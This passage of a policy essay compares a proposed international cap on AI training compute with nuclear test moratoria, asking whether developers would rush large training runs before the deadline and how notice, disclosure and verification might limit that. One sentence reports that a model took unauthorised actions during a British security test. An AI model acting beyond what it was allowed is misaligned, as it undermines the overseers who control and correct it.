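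The comparison also gives developers some reasons for caution. Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, gives a thief a working copy, whereas stealing nuclear test data alone does not give them a bomb. Lifland and colleagues note that Chinese companies can train their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. A company that rushed to finish a model before securing it could lose some of its advantage to competitors.

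Large runs are also harder to repeat than small tests. Los Alamos could try several versions of one small warhead in autumn 1958. A developer that put its whole cluster into a 70-day run would have no time for a second attempt if it found a serious mistake in the last week. It could fall back on an earlier saved version, so it would probably still have a model, but a sensible developer would leave time for mistakes by training a smaller model than it could in the full 70 days.

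### Busy clusters

In 1958 the United States had a second test area to turn to. Developers have less spare capacity. The disclosure that Larsen and Dean invented to illustrate their proposal has a company using its computing power as follows:

| Use | Share |
|---|---|
| Research to make models more capable | 64% |
| Serving customers, including work that also supplies training data | 21% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
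| Other research, such as safety | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The idle share includes broken machines, spares and chips that are not yet running, so the company could not use all of it. Even if it could, and it also cut off every customer and stopped its safety work, its research computing would rise to only about 1.5 times its current level. That is well below the uncorrected 3.4-fold increase in American tests in 1958, though close to the most cautious corrected figure of 1.4.

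The largest single run could grow much more. Suppose the company normally spent a quarter of its research computing, or 16 per cent of the total, on its biggest model. If it cancelled its experiments and gave that model the whole 64 per cent, it could make the run four times as large in the same time without taking any chips from customers. It would have to link enough chips together and give up research on later models, but a strict cap might prohibit training those models anyway.

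Buying more chips would take longer. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC manufactures them, using ASML's machines. If every developer tried to expand before the same date, they would bid for the same limited supply, and some developers' gains would come at others' expense. The United States and the Soviet Union did not have to compete for test sites. Most developers could not expand in ten weeks. In 21 months they could add chips, though it would be hard to tell how many they would have bought anyway. MIRI already saw investment in data centres consistent with much larger training runs over the following few years.

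This growth would make a rush hard to measure, as it does for the American tests of 1958. Training compute might rise severalfold during a long notice period even if nobody was responding to the cap. To distinguish a rush from ordinary growth, regulators would need to know what developers had planned before they heard about the cap.

### Who would race, and who would know

In 1958 Eisenhower had the final say on every American test, but no single person would have that power over AI training. Several companies would each decide how to use their own chips, and the governments negotiating the cap might also want the best possible models before it took effect.

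Companies already describe a similar problem with slowing down. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic thought a worldwide slowdown would probably be good, but expected rivals to race ahead if only one company stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated. A shared cap would solve the problem once it took effect. Until then, a company that held back would risk having a weaker model than its competitors when the cap began.

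The countries involved would disagree about how long to wait. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If that estimate still holds, a cap with two months' notice would begin while American companies were ahead, but one with a year's notice might not. Bethe's working group made a similar calculation in March 1958, when it compared the warheads the United States and the Soviet Union would have on a possible stopping date. China might therefore ask for more time, as it did in the test ban talks, while American companies used that time to stay ahead.

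Training is also harder to detect than an explosion. American instruments picked up most of the larger Soviet air tests in 1958, but nobody has a comparable instrument for training runs. A cluster of 100,000 chips is hard to hide because it needs large buildings and a lot of power, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers.

Smaller illegal runs would be even harder to find. At the speeds assumed above, 1,000 chips would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 29 days. MIRI concedes that such a run would be much less noticeable than one of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on 100,000 chips. Its draft lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. MIRI calculates that these would take 730 days to reach the limit, assuming they ran at full rated speed the whole time. At 40 per cent of that speed, they would take five years.

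Secrecy could make a rush larger or smaller. The Soviet Union in 1958 and Pakistan in 1998 could both point to a rival's tests to justify their own. If developers cannot see a rival's last training run before a cap, they have no specific run to respond to. But they also cannot be sure that no such run is taking place, so each might prepare for the worst.

### The case for a larger rush than in 1958

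There is most reason to expect a large rush before a treaty like MIRI's, with a low limit, existing models left in use and a year or more of notice. In 1958 American weapons scientists could hope to test again soon, but MIRI intends its treaty to last until AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. A developer that missed the deadline could lose its place in the industry for that long.

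The last models would also be worth far more than the last tests. The American government paid for its tests and earned nothing from them. A company could sell its last model for years, and the cap would prohibit new competitors from training one as large. Investors would have good reason to pay for the extra chips. UA.News reports that Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026.

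Several of the conditions that accompanied earlier test surges already exist in AI. Developers have rivals, and the largest developers usually have another model in preparation. Anthropic, for example, had intended to start training its next model in November. Unlike a country preparing a nuclear test, a developer does not need to dig a shaft or wait for the weather. It could make its largest run several times bigger just by reassigning chips it already has.

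Governments might not restrain their companies either. According to Axios, Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. If American officials thought Chinese developers were using the notice period to train, they could help their own companies do the same. In June 1974, the American government similarly planned its large tests before it had agreed on the treaty.

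This argument depends heavily on grandfathering and long notice. Without them, most of the gain would disappear.

### The case for a smaller rush

A government that agreed to such a cap would probably fear large training runs, whereas in 1958 both sides regarded their tests as useful and the fallout as an unfortunate side effect. Scher and colleagues see a case for banning training because the trained model itself might kill everyone, and they think leaders would agree to a ban only once they understood that danger. Leaders who believed this would have little reason to let companies train even larger models for another year, and could order a pause while they negotiated. Leaders who wanted a cap for milder reasons, such as protecting jobs, would not have the same reason to order a pause.

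Events in 2026 offer some support. Nolan (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which a model took unauthorised actions during a British security test. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks the month before. According to Diario TI, it suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a real competitive cost.

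Anthropic then postponed the main training run for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company wanted more time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Anthropic said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. It also promised to try waiting 14 days before using each new leading model for research to make later models more capable.

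Lifland's modelling suggests that these steps slow AI development less than they seem to. In his model, the six-week delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay. He expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

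Outsiders also have to take the company's word for most of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or can check when training begins. It adds that Anthropic released its new products on time. Tech Trenches still believes the company moved something, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share listing, where false statements carry legal risk.

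Even taken at face value, the delays do not show how a developer would behave before a deadline. Anthropic could wait until January because it would still be allowed to train then. If a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP had been due on 1 January, the same delay would have prevented it from training the model. The cluster in the example could perform about 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in six weeks. The pauses suggest that companies will accept a modest commercial cost for safety, but are weaker evidence that they would give up their last chance to train.

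Opinion inside the AI companies may be stronger evidence. In 1958 the weapons laboratories mostly wanted more tests, and the designers who objected to France's halt in 1992 had similar reasons. By contrast, Lifland and colleagues report that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers signed a letter in July 2026 asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone. Companies would need many of these people to carry out a rush before a cap, and some might refuse or report it.

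However, signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than missing a deadline, and the people who signed want a slowdown that binds their competitors too. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing despite their public concern. The testing record gives some independent reason to expect restraint, since countries reached most of the deadlines without a clear surge in testing. But the 1990s cases without a surge came after the main rivalry had ended, while the rivalry in AI continues.

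Limited capacity is the most reliable reason to expect only a small rush in total computing. We can infer little from it about the largest model, where a developer could gain most from hurrying. The two sides of the argument are therefore partly about different measurements. A regulator who watched only total chip use might see no surge, just as the American test total for 1975 doesn't show the large tests of March 1976.

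### Notice

The simplest way to reduce a rush is to give less notice. In the example, cutting the notice from 21 months to 70 days would shrink the largest possible training run by about nine-tenths. When the Soviet Union unilaterally stopped testing in 1985, its tests did not increase beforehand.

But a cap needs preparation before anyone will trust it. Under MIRI's draft, governments would have to find the existing chips, move large groups of them into monitored buildings and send in inspectors. This could take months, during which developers would know the cap was coming. A government could stop the largest runs quickly with a temporary pause, as Lifland and colleagues suggest, and build the permanent system during the pause. The pause would at first rely on weaker checks, much as the 1958 halt did.

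Early disclosure would also help. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the full version of the November proposal, suggests that companies publish an audited account of their computing about every two weeks. Dean and Larsen think extra checks could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. If disclosure began well before anyone set a date for a cap, regulators would have the baseline that historians lack for the Soviet tests of 1958, and companies could see whether their rivals were holding back.

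A cap may need to be lowered later, as better methods make smaller training runs more dangerous, and each reduction could set off another rush if developers saw it coming. MIRI's draft partly avoids this by letting the head of its technical body lower the limit immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days, while the United States and China decide whether to keep the change.

### Permitted final runs

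Governments could win developers' support for a cap by allowing them a few final training runs, as Chirac won over his weapons designers by allowing a last series of nuclear tests. The test record suggests that governments should fix the number and size of these runs in advance. The American test programme for autumn 1958 more than doubled between late August and the end of October. Nobody exceeded the limits that Congress set in 1992.

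A government introducing a compute cap could allow only runs that had already begun on the day of the announcement, each up to a declared number of FLOP. Also allowing planned runs would give developers a reason to invent ambitious plans.

If a cap exists because the next model might be catastrophic, however, promising developers that they may finish that model defeats the cap's purpose. Independent tests at stages during the run would reduce the danger but might fail to detect it. Final runs are easier to justify under a cap meant to slow AI gradually, as the AI Futures Project's limits would, than under one meant to prevent a single dangerous system.

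A government could avoid this problem by letting developers keep models they had finished before the announcement but requiring them to withdraw any larger model they finished afterwards. Developers would then have little commercial reason to use the notice period for training. Test bans could not work this way, because weapons designers would still know what they had learned from a test. Governments could order companies to stop using an AI model and delete it, although a country or company that kept a secret copy would still benefit. Regulators would also need reliable records of when each training run ended.

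Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, under which the United States and other powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting limits below what countries already have. Applying this fully to AI would mean withdrawing every model above the limit, including many that people use every day. Withdrawing them would remove most of the reward for rushing but make agreement much harder. MIRI's own draft does not require it.

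### Substitutes

A developer has less reason to hurry if it can do something nearly as valuable after the deadline. Weapons designers could do so with underground tests, and later with simulation. Under a compute cap, developers could still earn money by serving customers with existing models. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of computing power used to serve customers rises from about a fifth to 51 per cent after the change. MIRI's draft also allows exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, sometimes including training runs above the limit.

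Developers would probably value research into better methods more than any other substitute. It would let them keep improving their models without breaking a limit on FLOP, so they might accept an early date more willingly. But if the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, in five years a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could produce what now takes about 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, as much as the whole 70-day run in the example.

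Better training methods could produce the systems that a compute cap is meant to prevent, so MIRI would restrict research on them too. Simulation did not create this problem for test bans, because it let countries maintain and renew warheads without the explosions that the bans were meant to stop. Restricting research would make the cap last longer, but it would also give developers more reason to rush before the deadline, because they could expect less progress after it.
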